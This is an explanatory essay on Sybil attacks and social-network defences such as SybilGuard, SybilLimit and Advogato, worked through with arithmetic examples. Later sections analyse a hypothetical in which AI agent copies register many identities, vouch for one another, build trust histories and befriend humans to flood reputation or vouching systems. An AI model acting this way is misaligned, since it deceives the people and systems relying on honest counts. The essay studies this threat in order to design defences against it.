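# Can social-graph vouching keep out AI copies that vouch for one another?

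## What is a Sybil attack, and how can knowing who trusts whom help?

Many online systems rely on counting their participants' ratings or votes. A shop averages its customers' ratings, and a file-sharing network may let its users vote on whether a file is genuine. Such counts are meaningful only if each participant counts once. Suppose 600 people use the network and 599 of them vote that a file is fake. The remaining person has registered 1,000 accounts and uses them all to vote that it is genuine, so the file passes by 1,000 votes to 599.

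In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part in a system under many identities to gain more influence or resources than one participant should have. These are called Sybil identities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term, at Brian Zill's suggestion, in a short 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. The name comes from the title of a book about a patient with sixteen personalities (Yu, *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, 2011).

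Elections are the simplest target, but Sybil attacks also threaten distributed systems, in which many computers share a job with no machine in charge. Engineers design many of these systems to keep working as long as fewer than a third of the members are hostile. An attacker facing 1,000 honest machines can reach that limit by adding 500 fake identities. Raising the threshold does not help, because someone who can create identities for free can pass any threshold. But a defence can miss a few Sybil identities, as long as it keeps their number below what the system already tolerates.

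### Douceur's negative result

Douceur asked how a computer can know that two strangers on a network are different participants. In his model, some participants follow the rules and others do as they please. They all communicate by broadcasting messages, and each sees only an identity for any other participant, such as a cryptographic key. A trusted agency could certify that each identity belongs to a different participant. Without one, a participant has to test identities itself or accept those vouched for by identities it has already accepted.

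Douceur argued that a test can show that two participants are distinct only if it requires something one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass for ten participants. The tests also have to run at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine, using a new name each time, without limit.

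Vouching works no better. If a rule admits any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, an attacker with *q* identities inside can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. The first *q* may come from *q* colluders, or from fewer colluders with enough hardware. Even one weak attacker can gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 900 honest participants and *q* = 3, it can show a different name to each of 300 groups of three, one group after another, and get three honest vouchers for each name.

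A system could escape these results only if its participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else simultaneously, and the required number of vouchers exceeded the number of hostile or faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur thought that no large system could meet these conditions, so he concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. *Identity Amortization* (2026) still cites this result as the starting point for work on defences.

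*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) argues that the remedies people try in practice have related problems, and then proposes a new one.

- **Central registration** works if everyone shows a government document. But it is hard to find one body that users all over the world would trust, that body becomes a single target for attack, and many people will not hand over sensitive data to use a file-sharing program.
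- **Payment** for each identity needs a similar central body and also drives users away.
- **IP addresses**, the numbers that locate devices on the internet, are easy to collect. Spammers announce unused blocks of addresses as their own, and a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers) supplies thousands of real ones. A limit of one account per address also shuts out honest people who share an address, as Yu points out.
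- **Puzzles** for computers favour whoever owns more hardware. For puzzles that need a human, such as CAPTCHAs, an attacker can repost them on another website and let its visitors do the work. In 2011 Yu found a going rate of a few dollars per thousand.

There is, however, something that Douceur's model leaves out. Its participants begin as strangers, and in life people know one another.

### From vouches to a graph

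Suppose Alice and Bob meet. Each has a secret private key for making signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. Alice signs a statement that Bob's public key belongs to him, and Bob does the same for her. Each statement is a vouch, a participant's recorded claim that another is genuine, distinct or trustworthy. The encryption program PGP builds its "web of trust" this way. Systems differ in what a vouch asserts. In SybilGuard, two people who link to each other also trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack.

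A trust graph has a node for each participant and an edge between any two who trust or vouch for each other. The honest region consists of the participants who hold one identity each and follow the rules. An attack edge joins an honest participant to a Sybil identity, and *g* is the number of attack edges.

Creating more identities doesn't give an attacker more attack edges. In SybilGuard, each pair of friends agrees on a secret key outside the system, for instance by telephone. If Malory tricks Alice into becoming friends, Malory can share their key with a thousand Sybil identities, but Alice will treat everything that arrives under that key as coming over the same edge. So *g* depends on how many honest people the attacker has befriended.

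A small example shows how this can give the attacker away. Six honest people sit round a table, and each has an edge to everyone except the person directly opposite, so each has four edges and there are twelve in all. An attacker creates four Sybil identities and joins each to the other three, which adds six edges. One of the honest people befriends one of the Sybil identities, so *g* = 1. The graph now has ten nodes and nineteen edges.

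The cut around a group of nodes is the set of edges that connect the group to the rest of the graph. The group's volume is the sum of its members' edge counts. Conductance is the number of edges in the cut divided by the volume. (In *Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Network Community Detection*, Leskovec, Lang and Mahoney (2010) divide by the smaller of the group's volume and the volume of everything outside it, which is the group's volume in all the cases below.) Three of the Sybil identities have three edges each and the fourth has four, so the volume is 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13. One edge leaves the group, so the conductance is 1/13, or about 0.08.

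By comparison, three honest people in neighbouring seats, none of whom holds the attack edge, have a volume of 12. The three edges among them use six of the twelve edge ends, so six edges leave the group, and its conductance is 6/12 = 0.5.

| Group | Edges leaving | Volume | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest neighbours | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Four Sybil identities, one attack edge | 1 | 13 | 0.08 |
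| Five Sybil identities, one attack edge | 1 | 21 | 0.05 |
| Four Sybil identities, twelve attack edges | 12 | 24 | 0.50 |

Adding a fifth Sybil identity with edges to the other four makes the cluster stand out more. More attack edges help the attacker, but the original cluster needs twelve, three for each of its four Sybil identities, to reach the conductance of the honest group of three.

Nobody can check every possible group in a large network, so the defences use random walks. A walker starts at some node, follows one of its edges at random, and repeats this at each node it reaches. Mixing time is the number of steps after which the walker's position no longer depends on where it started. A graph is fast mixing if this number grows only as the logarithm of the graph's size, so making a network a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of steps. Yu suggests that 20 or 30 steps would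 usually be enough for up to a million people, if social networks are fast mixing.

Low conductance slows mixing. A walk that has been inside the four-member Sybil cluster for a while has roughly a one-in-thirteen chance of leaving at each step, which is the cluster's conductance. A walk that begins among the honest people tends to stay there for the same reason. SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use this tendency to provably limit how many Sybil identities an honest participant accepts.

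No one can tell from the graph alone which side of a thin cut is honest. The four Sybil identities might be a family that keeps to itself. A defence therefore needs a seed, a participant trusted from the start, from whom it computes trust in others. In SybilGuard, each honest participant serves as their own seed, and the defence does not need to give dishonest participants correct answers. As *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts, Cheng and Friedman similarly proved that no reputation scoring rule that treats all participants alike can withstand Sybil attacks, though some rules that treat them differently can.

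*SoK* (2013), by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, compared four regular features of social networks and found that conductance was the hardest for an attacker to imitate. The test attached a Sybil region to a real network, using an exact duplicate of that network. The attacker could reproduce the normal spread of friend counts without any attack edges. One attack edge was enough to keep the graph's diameter, the longest distance between any two nodes, from more than doubling. The tendency of a person's friends to know each other also changed too little to reliably signal an attack. Conductance changed more. In a Facebook network of 63,392 users, it was about 0.020 before the attack and fell to 0.005 when the attacker had 8,119 attack edges. Conductance no longer revealed the attack when there were 81,434 attack edges, or about 1.3 per honest user, because it had returned to 0.020.

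### The assumption that links are scarce

These defenses therefore depend on the assumption that an attacker can create identities freely but can create few trust relationships with honest people. The first half assumes a strong attacker. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) even lets the attacker draw any edges it likes among its own identities and see the whole graph. I will call the second half the scarcity assumption.

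The trust flowing into a Sybil cluster is limited by the attack edges that enter it from outside. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, notes that an attacker "cannot unilaterally create" these edges. An honest person has to agree to each one. Yu and colleagues, who made the original case, judge that winning over more honest people in person would be "quite difficult" at scale, but they offer no measurement. They set a high bar for friendship, with colleagues and relatives in mind rather than chat-room contacts. They also ask each honest participant to keep to a fixed maximum of perhaps 30 edges, so that an attacker who takes over one account gains only a few links.

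The defences also need the honest region to be fast mixing, since otherwise an honest village with few outside ties looks much like a Sybil cluster. Alvisi and colleagues called the validity of both assumptions "at best dubious". If the honest region mixes slowly, the defences shut out some honest people or their limits loosen, but if attack edges are unlimited, no defence of this type can tell the two regions apart.

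### How copies differ from fake accounts

The designers of these schemes had human attackers in mind, and SybilGuard states this explicitly in its model. However many accounts a human opens, they have only one person's waking hours to spend on friendships. Judith Donath describes the same limit in the epigraph of Douceur's paper, where she reports a claim that only a person's "time and energy" restrict how many online personas they can have.

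An ordinary fake account does nothing until its operator logs in or a script posts something, and an hour the operator spends on one account can't be spent on the others. A copy is one of several separately running instances of the same AI model or digital mind. Each copy can hold its own conversations and keep its own friends while the others do the same.

If one human operator can keep up 50 friendships, spreading them over a thousand fake accounts still leaves *g* at 50. If each of a thousand AI copies can keep up 50, *g* could reach 50,000. In the example at the table, the twelve attack edges that hid the Sybil cluster come to three friends per copy. Copies need computing power, which puts some limit on their number, but *Deliberative Curation* puts the marginal cost of creating an agent identity near zero and notes that an adversary can use a program to start thousands. This doesn't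 prove that people would befriend the copies, but it means the attacker's limited time is no longer a reason to expect few attack edges.

Two copies with enough hardware would pass Douceur's test as two, because they can do what one could not, such as talk to two people at once. They also don't need forged credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a "Sybil swarm" of agent identities that are each distinct and valid. A scheme that allots one place per actor will still class such copies as Sybil identities if it attributes them to the same actor, whether or not each has a real mind. If copies are persons, what the scheme ought to count is a moral question.

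*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) outlines how such an attack might work in commerce. An AI agent wants business from other agents, which consult a shared pool of reviews before dealing with anyone. It registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build up clean records, until it looks like a popular supplier with many independent customers. The pool uses the number of endorsements as a sign of trust and has no way to detect that they all come from one agent.

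That scenario includes two of the three abilities that a vouching scheme would have to withstand. Mutual vouching is the easiest for copies, but it adds edges only inside the Sybil region, which made the cluster easier to spot in the worked example. A system that only counts vouches lacks this protection. The third ability, befriending humans, is absent from the scenario and threatens the graph defences more directly, because every success adds an attack edge.

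The remaining ability is building a trust history, a record of conduct and relationships that gives others reason to trust an identity. Yu and colleagues already considered such records insufficient against human attackers, because a Sybil identity can behave well at first and attack later, and deleting someone's backup files does much more harm than storing them did good. A human who wants a thousand good records has to maintain a thousand accounts for as long as the records take to build, while AI copies could build theirs in parallel.

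## How do SybilGuard and SybilLimit limit the number of fake identities?

SybilGuard lets a participant decide whether to accept a stranger without anyone seeing the whole trust graph. Yu and colleagues, who first published it in 2006, call the participant the verifier and the stranger the suspect. If Alice, the verifier, accepts Carol, the suspect, then Alice is willing to deal with Carol, for example by keeping backups on Carol's computer.

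Alice and Carol each send routes through the network, and Alice accepts Carol if enough of their routes cross. Alice can't look for a thin cut between herself and Carol directly, because she knows only her own friends. Even with a full map, finding the cut with the fewest edges for the number of people it separates is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph.

### Why routes merge

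SybilGuard uses a variant of the random walk called a random route, in which each participant makes the random choices once, in advance. Bob's computer numbers his edges and creates a routing table that pairs each edge a route can arrive on with one edge it will leave on. Suppose Bob has three friends, and his table pairs edge 1 with edge 3, edge 2 with edge 1, and edge 3 with edge 2. Any route that reaches Bob from his first friend then goes on to his third, no matter who started it or when it arrives. The table changes only when Bob gains or loses a friend.

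Because the tables are random, a single route behaves almost exactly like a random walk. Unlike two random walks, two routes that cross the same edge in the same direction stay together from then on, because each node's table always matches a given incoming edge to the same outgoing edge.

A route can also be traced backwards. Bob's table sends routes that arrive by different edges out by different edges, so anyone who knows how a route left Bob can work out how it reached him. If a route crosses from Bob to Dana on its seventh step, it can have started in only one place. More generally, exactly one possible route crosses a given edge in a given direction at a given step.

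All this holds only where participants follow the rules. A Sybil identity can send a route anywhere, but it cannot control the route's path among honest participants.

### How Alice checks Carol

Each participant sends one route of a fixed length *l* along each of their edges, and the nodes on the route record that participant's public key. Every node keeps a table for each of its edges, with *l* lines per table. The first line holds the key of the participant whose route arrived over that edge on its first step, the second line holds the key of the one whose route arrived on its second step, and so on. When Bob passes a table to Dana, she moves every key down one line, adds Bob's at the top, and drops the key that was on the last line because that route has run its full length. Each line holds only one key, so each possible route can register only one identity.

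Participants also pass a second set of tables in the opposite direction to learn which nodes lie on their own routes. Friends protect all these messages with the secret keys they agreed on outside the system.

When Carol asks Alice to accept her, she sends Alice the list of nodes on her routes. For each of her own routes, Alice finds the first node that is also on one of Carol's and asks it whether Carol's key is in one of its tables. Alice accepts Carol if the answer is yes for a majority of Alice's routes.

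Sending a route along every edge also prevents a participant from keeping two keys registered after a routing table changes. If participants had only one route each, Malory could register one key, wait until a newcomer's arrival changed a routing table, and then register a second key along the new path while the first stayed on the old one. With a route along every edge, each line in each table has exactly one rightful owner, whose key will have overwritten the stale one once the tables settle.

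### How long a route has to be

If routes are too short, Alice's will miss Carol's and she will turn honest people away. The length they need follows from the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday. Suppose Alice's route contains *k* nodes drawn at random from *n*, and so does Carol's. Each of Carol's nodes misses all of Alice's with probability 1 − *k*/*n*. All *k* of them miss with probability

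(1 − *k*/*n*)^*k* ≈ e^(−*k*²/*n*).

If two routes each contain *k* random nodes in a network of *n* people, the chance that they have no node in common is about 37% when *k* equals √*n* and 5% when *k* is 1.73 times √*n*. In a network of a million people, two routes of 1,730 random nodes each therefore have a 95% chance of sharing at least one, although each route covers less than 0.2% of the network.

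Each node on a route is a friend of the one before, so successive nodes are not independent draws. But in a fast-mixing graph, a walker's position is nearly independent of where it was about log *n* steps earlier. A route of √*n* × log *n* steps therefore contains about √*n* independent draws, so SybilGuard sets the route length *l* to that size, up to a constant factor. In simulations on an artificial social network of a million people with 24 friends each on average, Yu and colleagues found that 95% of pairs of single routes met within 1,906 steps.

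No participant knows *n*, so Alice must estimate the route length herself. She takes a short random walk to another participant, and the two check how long their routes must be to intersect. She repeats this, takes the median result and multiplies it by 2.1. An attacker can corrupt a sample if one of the routes enters the Sybil region, but even with 2,500 attack edges, fewer than 20% of the samples had such a route, too few to shift the median much.

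### The limit of *g* times *l*

Suppose that Malory has created a million Sybil identities but has only one attack edge, and that Alice's route stays among honest participants. A Sybil identity's route can meet Alice's only if it crosses the attack edge first. Malory can start as many routes as she likes, but after crossing that edge they all take the same path and reach Alice's route at the same node, over the same edge. That node's table for that edge has *l* lines, so it can hold at most *l* of Malory's keys.

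Each further attack edge gives Malory at most one more such table. With *g* attack edges, Alice therefore accepts at most *g* × *l* Sybil identities, however many Malory has created.

This limit still allows many Sybil identities. When *l* is 1,906, one attack edge can let in 1,906 of them, and about 525 attack edges can let in a million, which is as many as there are honest people in the simulated network.

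### When a route escapes

The argument so far depends on Alice's route staying in the honest region. If the route crosses an attack edge, it escapes that region, and Malory can make it appear to meet any route she likes. Yu and colleagues prove that a random walk of length *l* from a randomly chosen honest participant escapes with probability at most *gl*/*n*.

Suppose all *n* honest participants start a walk at the same time. A popular participant receives more walkers but also has more edges to send them along, so the expected number of walkers crossing any edge in a given direction is at most one per step, or *l* over the whole walk. Yu uses this fact in his tutorial. On average, then, walkers cross the *g* attack edges at most *gl* times in total, so no more than *gl* of the *n* walks can escape.

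In a network of 1,000,000 people with routes of 2,000 steps, the probability that a randomly chosen honest person's route crosses an attack edge is at most 0.2% with one attack edge and at most 10% with 50. With 500 attack edges, the upper bound is 100%, so it is no longer informative.

In simulation, routes escaped much less often than this. Even with 2,500 attack edges, 99.8% of honest participants had most of their routes stay in the honest region. These participants can rely on the limit, but it is 2,500 × 1,906, or almost 4.8 million Sybil identities, which is nearly five for every honest person. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, about 100 attackers were needed to create 2,500 attack edges, so each had to win the trust of about 25 honest people.

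### Many short routes

Long routes cause both problems, because they give each attack edge more room for Sybil keys and are more likely to escape. SybilLimit, which Yu and colleagues published in 2008, uses many short routes instead. In the million-person simulation, each participant had 10,000 routes of ten steps. In general, each participant has *r* routes of *w* steps, where *w* is the mixing time (of order log *n* in a fast-mixing graph). The number of routes, *r*, is a fixed multiple of √*m*, where *m* is the number of edges between honest participants.

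With a single set of routing tables, someone with 24 friends could have only 24 different routes. SybilLimit therefore repeats the procedure *r* times, with new tables each time. Within one round, all suspects' routes still follow the same tables, so they merge and can be traced back as before. Verifiers' routes use a separate set of rounds, which keeps Alice's routes independent of Carol's. To limit the extra storage and traffic, a computer can regenerate its tables from one stored random number and send the messages for all rounds together. Yu and colleagues estimated that an average participant in a network of a million would send about 1,300 kilobytes every few days, compared with 400 for SybilGuard.

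The other change is that only the last edge of each route, called its tail, matters. The node at the tail's far end records the key of whoever started the route. The intersection condition now requires Alice and Carol to share a tail, and the node there to confirm that it has recorded Carol's key.

SybilLimit compares edges rather than nodes because well-connected people appear on many more routes than others, while a long enough walk is equally likely to end on any edge, whatever the graph looks like. The birthday calculation then works for edges as it did for nodes, so if *r* is a few times √*m*, two honest participants will almost certainly share a tail.

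Malory gets far fewer places to register keys in SybilLimit than in SybilGuard. In each round, her routes over one attack edge merge into a single path, and they can end on any of the first *w* edges of that path. This gives her at most *w* tails in the honest region. Yu and colleagues call these tails tainted. Over all rounds, she gets at most *r* × *w* per attack edge. In the simulation that is 100,000, while a SybilGuard attack edge would give her about 1.8 million table lines (1,906 + 1,905 + … + 1).

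If every tainted tail let in an identity, SybilLimit would be much worse than SybilGuard, which admits at most 1,906 per attack edge. But a tainted tail is useful to Malory only if Alice has the same one. Each of Alice's *r* tails is equally likely to be any of the 2*m* edge directions in the honest region, and at most *g* × *r* × *w* tails are tainted. The expected number of matches is therefore at most

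*r* × (*g* × *r* × *w*) / 2*m* = *g* × *w* × (*r*²/2*m*).

Since *r* is a fixed multiple of √*m*, the last factor is constant, and the number of matches grows only as *g* × *w*, or *g* log *n*. Malory does best by using a different identity for every tainted tail, but even then she can't get more identities than there are matches.

### The balance condition

A ten-step route is much less likely to escape than a 2,000-step one. With 50 attack edges and a million people, its chance of escaping is at most 0.05%. But Alice has 10,000 such routes, so on average up to five of them escape, and she doesn't know which. Malory can fake a match for any number of identities on the tails of those routes.

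SybilLimit's balance condition limits how many people Alice can accept through each tail. Whenever she accepts someone, she adds one to the count of the least-used tail they share. She refuses a suspect who would push that count above *h* times the average count for her tails, or *h* times log *r* if the average is below log *r*. Yu and colleagues set the constant *h* to 4. Honest suspects seldom reach the limit because they spread fairly evenly over Alice's tails, but a large number of Sybil identities coming through the same few tails will soon reach it.

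If Alice accepts about *n* people through *r* tails, the average count per tail is *n*/*r* and the limit per tail is *h* × *n*/*r*. At most about *r* × *gw*/*n* of her tails escape. Multiplying that number by the limit gives *h* × *g* × *w*, so the escaping tails also let in on the order of *g* log *n* Sybil identities.

Each Sybil identity that Alice accepts raises the average, which raises the limit and lets in more Sybil identities, but this effect dies out quickly. Suppose Malory gets 100 more identities in through each of five escaping tails. The average over 10,000 tails goes up by 0.05 and the limit by 0.2. Filling that extra room raises the limit by only another 0.0004.

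Malory can also use the balance condition against honest people by filling up the tails they need. Yu and colleagues prove that she can get only a small fraction of honest people refused this way.

Alice can't calculate how many routes to use, because no one can tell her *m*. Instead, she takes short routes and collects the people at their ends as a benchmark group, which is mostly honest. She then starts with one route and keeps doubling the number until she accepts, say, 95% of the group. Malory could make her stop too early by faking matches for the honest people in the group, but Malory can't tell which honest people are in it. She would have to fake matches for the other honest people too, and Alice would then accept them, as she should. Using too few routes also doesn't raise the limit on Sybil identities.

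### What SybilLimit guarantees

The main theorem assumes that the honest region is fast mixing and that *g* is of smaller order than *n*/log *n*, which means that *g* divided by *n*/log *n* shrinks towards zero as the network grows. For any small constants ε and δ, there are then settings for *w* and *r* that protect at least a fraction 1 − ε of honest verifiers. Each of these verifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, accepts at least a fraction 1 − ε of the honest participants and at most on the order of log *n* Sybil identities per attack edge. Yu and colleagues sketch the argument in the paper and leave the full proof to a technical report.

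Yu later restated the theorem for honest regions that mix more slowly. If the mixing time is *t*, the limit is of order *t* fake identities per attack edge, so doubling the mixing time roughly doubles the limit. The theorem holds only if *g* is of smaller order than *n*/*t*. A system could keep its routes short instead, but then verifiers would wrongly reject more honest people.

The guarantee leaves out some honest verifiers because the escape bound is an average. With ten-step routes, a million people and 1,000 attack edges, the average probability of escape is at most 1%. So at most a tenth of honest participants can have a probability above 10%, but for some of them it may be far higher. These are mostly people close to the attack edges. Yu gives the example of someone with ten friends, only one of them honest, who would seem from their connections to belong more to the Sybil region than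 to the honest one.

An attacker can make a chosen person's judgements about others unreliable by concentrating attack edges around them, as Viswanath and colleagues did to one honest participant in an experiment that Yu discusses. Yu replies that this does not contradict the theorem, because an attacker with a fixed number of attack edges can't surround everyone. That seems right, but if a few trusted members decided for everyone, an attacker would need to surround only them. SybilLimit avoids this by having each participant judge for themselves.

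Yu and colleagues also prove that no defence that relies only on mixing time can do much better than SybilLimit. An attacker can attach a small group of Sybil identities, say five, to each of *g* honest people, using one attack edge per group. The larger graph's mixing time is still of order log *n*, so such a defence can't distinguish these groups from families with few outside ties. It must therefore accept at least a constant number of Sybil identities per attack edge. SybilLimit's limit is higher than this minimum by at most a factor of log *n*. A defence that also used some other property of the graph might do better.

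### The million-person simulations

Yu and colleagues compared the two protocols on the artificial million-person network from the SybilGuard tests.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per route | 1,906 | 10 |
| Routes per participant | one per friend | 10,000 |
| Order of Sybil identities accepted per attack edge | √*n* log *n* | log *n* |
| Number accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
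| Attack edges before Sybil identities outnumber honest people | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Order that *g* must stay below | √*n*/log *n* | *n*/log *n* |

SybilGuard's figure of 2,000 is the limit itself, since each attack edge can let in as many identities as a route has steps. SybilLimit's figure of 10 comes from simulating what its designers had worked out to be the attacker's best strategy. The gap between the two figures is still too large for this difference to explain.

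SybilLimit also accepted about ten Sybil identities per attack edge on data from Friendster and LiveJournal, two social networks of over 900,000 people each. On a network of 106,002 researchers linked by joint papers, it accepted about 20 per attack edge, and the accepted Sybil identities matched honest people in number at about 5,000 attack edges. These results depend on how quickly the networks mix, which other researchers dispute.

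The number of Sybil identities accepted per attack edge hardly falls in small networks. In groups of 100 people taken from the same data, it was still between 10 and 20, so five to ten attack edges would be enough to admit as many Sybil identities as there are honest members. SybilLimit therefore gives a small community little protection unless its members are very careful about whom they befriend.

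### Later designs

SybilInfer, which Danezis and Mittal published in 2009, is one of three later schemes that build on the same idea. It works from a full map of the graph. It looks for a set of participants in which short walks from any member end up spread evenly over the set, and it treats everyone in that set as honest. Yu reports that it did much better than SybilLimit in a test on an artificial network of 1,000 people, but it has no proven limit on how many Sybil identities it lets through.

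SumUp, described in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009), counts votes instead of admitting participants. Each vote travels along trust links to a trusted vote collector, and most links can carry only one vote. An attack edge therefore usually lets through at most one false vote, however many Sybil identities are behind it. Links near the collector can carry more so that honest votes don't get stuck there. This works because few people vote on any one item. On the news site Digg, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, which is about 1% of active users. In tests on real social networks, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes. An attack edge close to the collector can let in more false votes, so SumUp reduces the capacity of links that have carried votes the collector later marks as bad.

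Gatekeeper (2011) adapts SumUp's method to admit participants without a central authority. It hands out tickets from several randomly chosen starting points, and participants pass them on to their friends. A verifier accepts anyone who has received tickets from enough of the starting points. Gatekeeper admits at most on the order of log *g* fake identities per attack edge, which is fewer than SybilLimit admits when there are few attack edges. But it needs a further assumption about the shape of the honest region, and Yu knew of no theoretical support for that assumption.

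All three still assume that attack edges are scarce. SumUp and Gatekeeper reduce the number of false votes or identities that each attack edge lets in, but neither stops an attacker from making more attack edges. Tran and colleagues list difficulty in establishing trust links as a requirement.

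## Can copies get in by vouching for one another?

Copies can get in by vouching for one another if the system only counts vouches. Douceur showed that if *q* vouches admit a newcomer, *q* identities already inside can admit any number of others. Limiting how many vouches each member can give slows the copies down, but doesn't stop them if the limit is high enough to admit honest newcomers.

### Rationed vouches

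Suppose a forum admits any newcomer for whom three members vouch, and each member may vouch ten times. Three AI copies each persuade three human members to vouch for them, which takes nine human vouches. (Six would be enough if the copies joined one at a time and each vouched for the ones after it.) The three copies now have thirty vouches to give, so they can admit ten more copies without further help from humans. Those ten have a hundred vouches, enough to admit another 33. The table ignores the leftover vouches in each round.

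| Round | New copies | Copies inside |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 33 | 46 |
| 3 | 110 | 156 |
| 4 | 366 | 522 |
| 5 | 1,220 | 1,742 |

The total passes a million in the eleventh round.

If each newcomer needs *q* vouches and each member may give *a*, each round of copies is about *a*/*q* times as large as the one before. If *a* is greater than *q*, the rounds keep growing. If they are equal, every round admits as many copies as the last, so the total still grows forever. The total is limited only if *a* is less than *q*. *N* copies then need *qN* vouches but can supply at most *aN* themselves, so with *h* vouches from humans, at most *h*/(*q* − *a*) copies can get in.

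The same arithmetic applies to honest people. If newcomers need three vouches and members may give only two, a hundred founders and everyone who joins after them can admit at most 200 people in total. A forum that wants its honest membership to keep growing has to allow each member enough vouches that copies can keep multiplying too.

SybilLimit does not have this problem. In the million-person simulation, Yu and colleagues found that it accepted about ten Sybil identities per attack edge. At that rate, nine attack edges would admit about 90 copies, whether the attacker had a thousand or a billion. In the forum, the number of admitted copies passes 90 in the third round.

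Whether copies can get in by vouching for one another depends on how much a copy's vouch counts. In the forum, every copy that gets in gets ten new vouches to give, and each counts as much as a founder's. Under a flow rule, trust starts from a seed. Copies can divide the trust that reaches them from outside their group, but they can't add to it. SybilLimit's routes have a similar effect.

### Why the rule needs a seed

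A reputation function turns a trust graph into a score for each participant. It is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of edges, so participants who swap places in the graph also swap scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is Sybilproof. For every such function, there is some network in which an attacker can use extra identities to catch up with a participant who used to rank above her.

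*A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) gives a short argument for why a trust system needs a seed, which also explains this result. Suppose Alice scores higher than Malory. Malory creates a Sybil double of every participant, including herself, and joins two doubles wherever the originals have an edge. The graph now has two identical halves. Swapping everyone with their double would leave the pattern of edges unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Alice and her double the same score. Malory controls that double, so she now has an identity that scores as high as Alice, even though no honest person has vouched for any of the new identities.

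A seed prevents this because it sits in only one half of the graph. The copies have no edges to that half, so no trust reaches them.

*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric functions fail even if Malory can add only one extra identity.

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, can work with or without a trusted starting point. It models a surfer who starts on a web page and follows random links, stopping at each page with probability *p*. A page's score is the chance that the surfer stops there. If the surfer is equally likely to start on any page, an attacker gains score just by creating pages.

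Ruderman proves that this changes if the surfer never starts on one of the attacker's pages. The surfer can then reach them only through honest pages that link to them, and on each visit to an honest page, the surfer stops there with probability *p*. The attacker's pages therefore have a combined score of at most 1/*p* − 1 times what those honest pages scored before the attack, or four times if *p* is 0.2. The attacker can't raise this limit by adding pages or linking them to one another.

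### Testing copies one at a time

A seed is necessary, but some rules that use one still let in any number of copies. One of the non-symmetric functions is maximum flow. It treats edges as pipes of limited width, and a participant's score is the most trust that could flow to them from the seed. Loiseau's slides give the theorem that no Sybil identity can score higher under this rule than its owner could alone. (They add that an attacker may still improve her ranking relative to others, which Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, deny.)

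But Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow does not limit the combined score of all the Sybil identities. Suppose a system admits anyone who can receive three units of trust, and each vouch carries one unit. Malory gets three humans to vouch for one copy each, and those three copies each vouch for all her other copies. The other copies all pass, because the system tests them separately and counts the same three units each time.

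Levien (2002), in *Attack resistant trust metrics*, argues that every rule that judges participants separately has this weakness. The attacker finds an accepted participant with the fewest vouchers, say *n*, and imitates the pattern of vouches around them. This takes *n*² vouches from people the attacker has fooled, after which the rule will accept anything the attacker wants. With three vouchers, that is nine vouches, as in the forum. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already designed a flow-based rule that reached the theoretical best in their analysis, but Levien wanted one that would keep working after accepting a few bad participants. He proposed calculating the result for the whole group at once, so that trust used for one participant is no longer available for another.

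### Advogato

Levien used such a rule to run Advogato, a website for free software developers that he launched in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site ran the calculation once for each level. Accepted members could post articles and edit project information.

Trust can be pictured as a supply of 800 tokens that starts at the seed. Anyone who receives tokens keeps one and can pass the rest to people they have certified. A participant's capacity, the most tokens they can handle, falls with distance from the seed. Ruderman gives it as 200 for people one or two steps away and 50 for those three steps away. The software looks for the distribution that leaves the most people with a token and accepts those people.

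Suppose a member with a capacity of 50 certifies a copy. That member keeps one token, so at most 49 can reach the copies, and each accepted copy uses one up. Even if the copies certify one another thousands of times, they only pass around the same 49 tokens. In general, the number of bad accounts that get in is at most the sum of (*c* − 1) over all members who have certified a bad account, where *c* is a member's capacity.

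This limit depends heavily on where the fooled members are. It is nine copies for nine fooled members with a capacity of 2 each, and 1,791 for nine with a capacity of 200 each. The actual maximum is lower than 1,791 because the seed has only 800 tokens.

Ruderman also found a gap in the guarantee. An attacker can raise members' capacities during the attack by bringing them closer to the seed. In his example, the attacker has won over one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members on the fringe. The fringe members each have a capacity of 1, so they have nothing to pass on, and the limit should be 399. But the attacker gets the first member to certify one of its accounts, then uses that account to certify everyone on the fringe. Their capacities rise to 25 each, and the limit rises to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

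Ruderman takes this to mean that up to 9,999 bad accounts could get in. But tokens would still have to reach the fringe members from the seed, so the actual number could be much lower. In a later blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, he argues that an attacker's gain can grow with the square of the cost.

Even in this attack, the copies' vouches for one another create no trust. The harm comes from an attacker's account vouching for humans, because Advogato lets that vouch change the humans' capacities. A flow rule therefore has to stop attackers from affecting how much trust honest people may pass on. PageRank meets this condition when its starting points are fixed, because Ruderman's limit uses scores from before the attack.

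Advogato's members also certified people carelessly. Someone created a fake account for the free software leader Richard Stallman under his initials, "rms", and 288 users certified it as a Master. Only three accounts had more Master certifications. One user explained that he was fairly sure the account wasn't Stallman's, but that Stallman deserved the recognition anyway.

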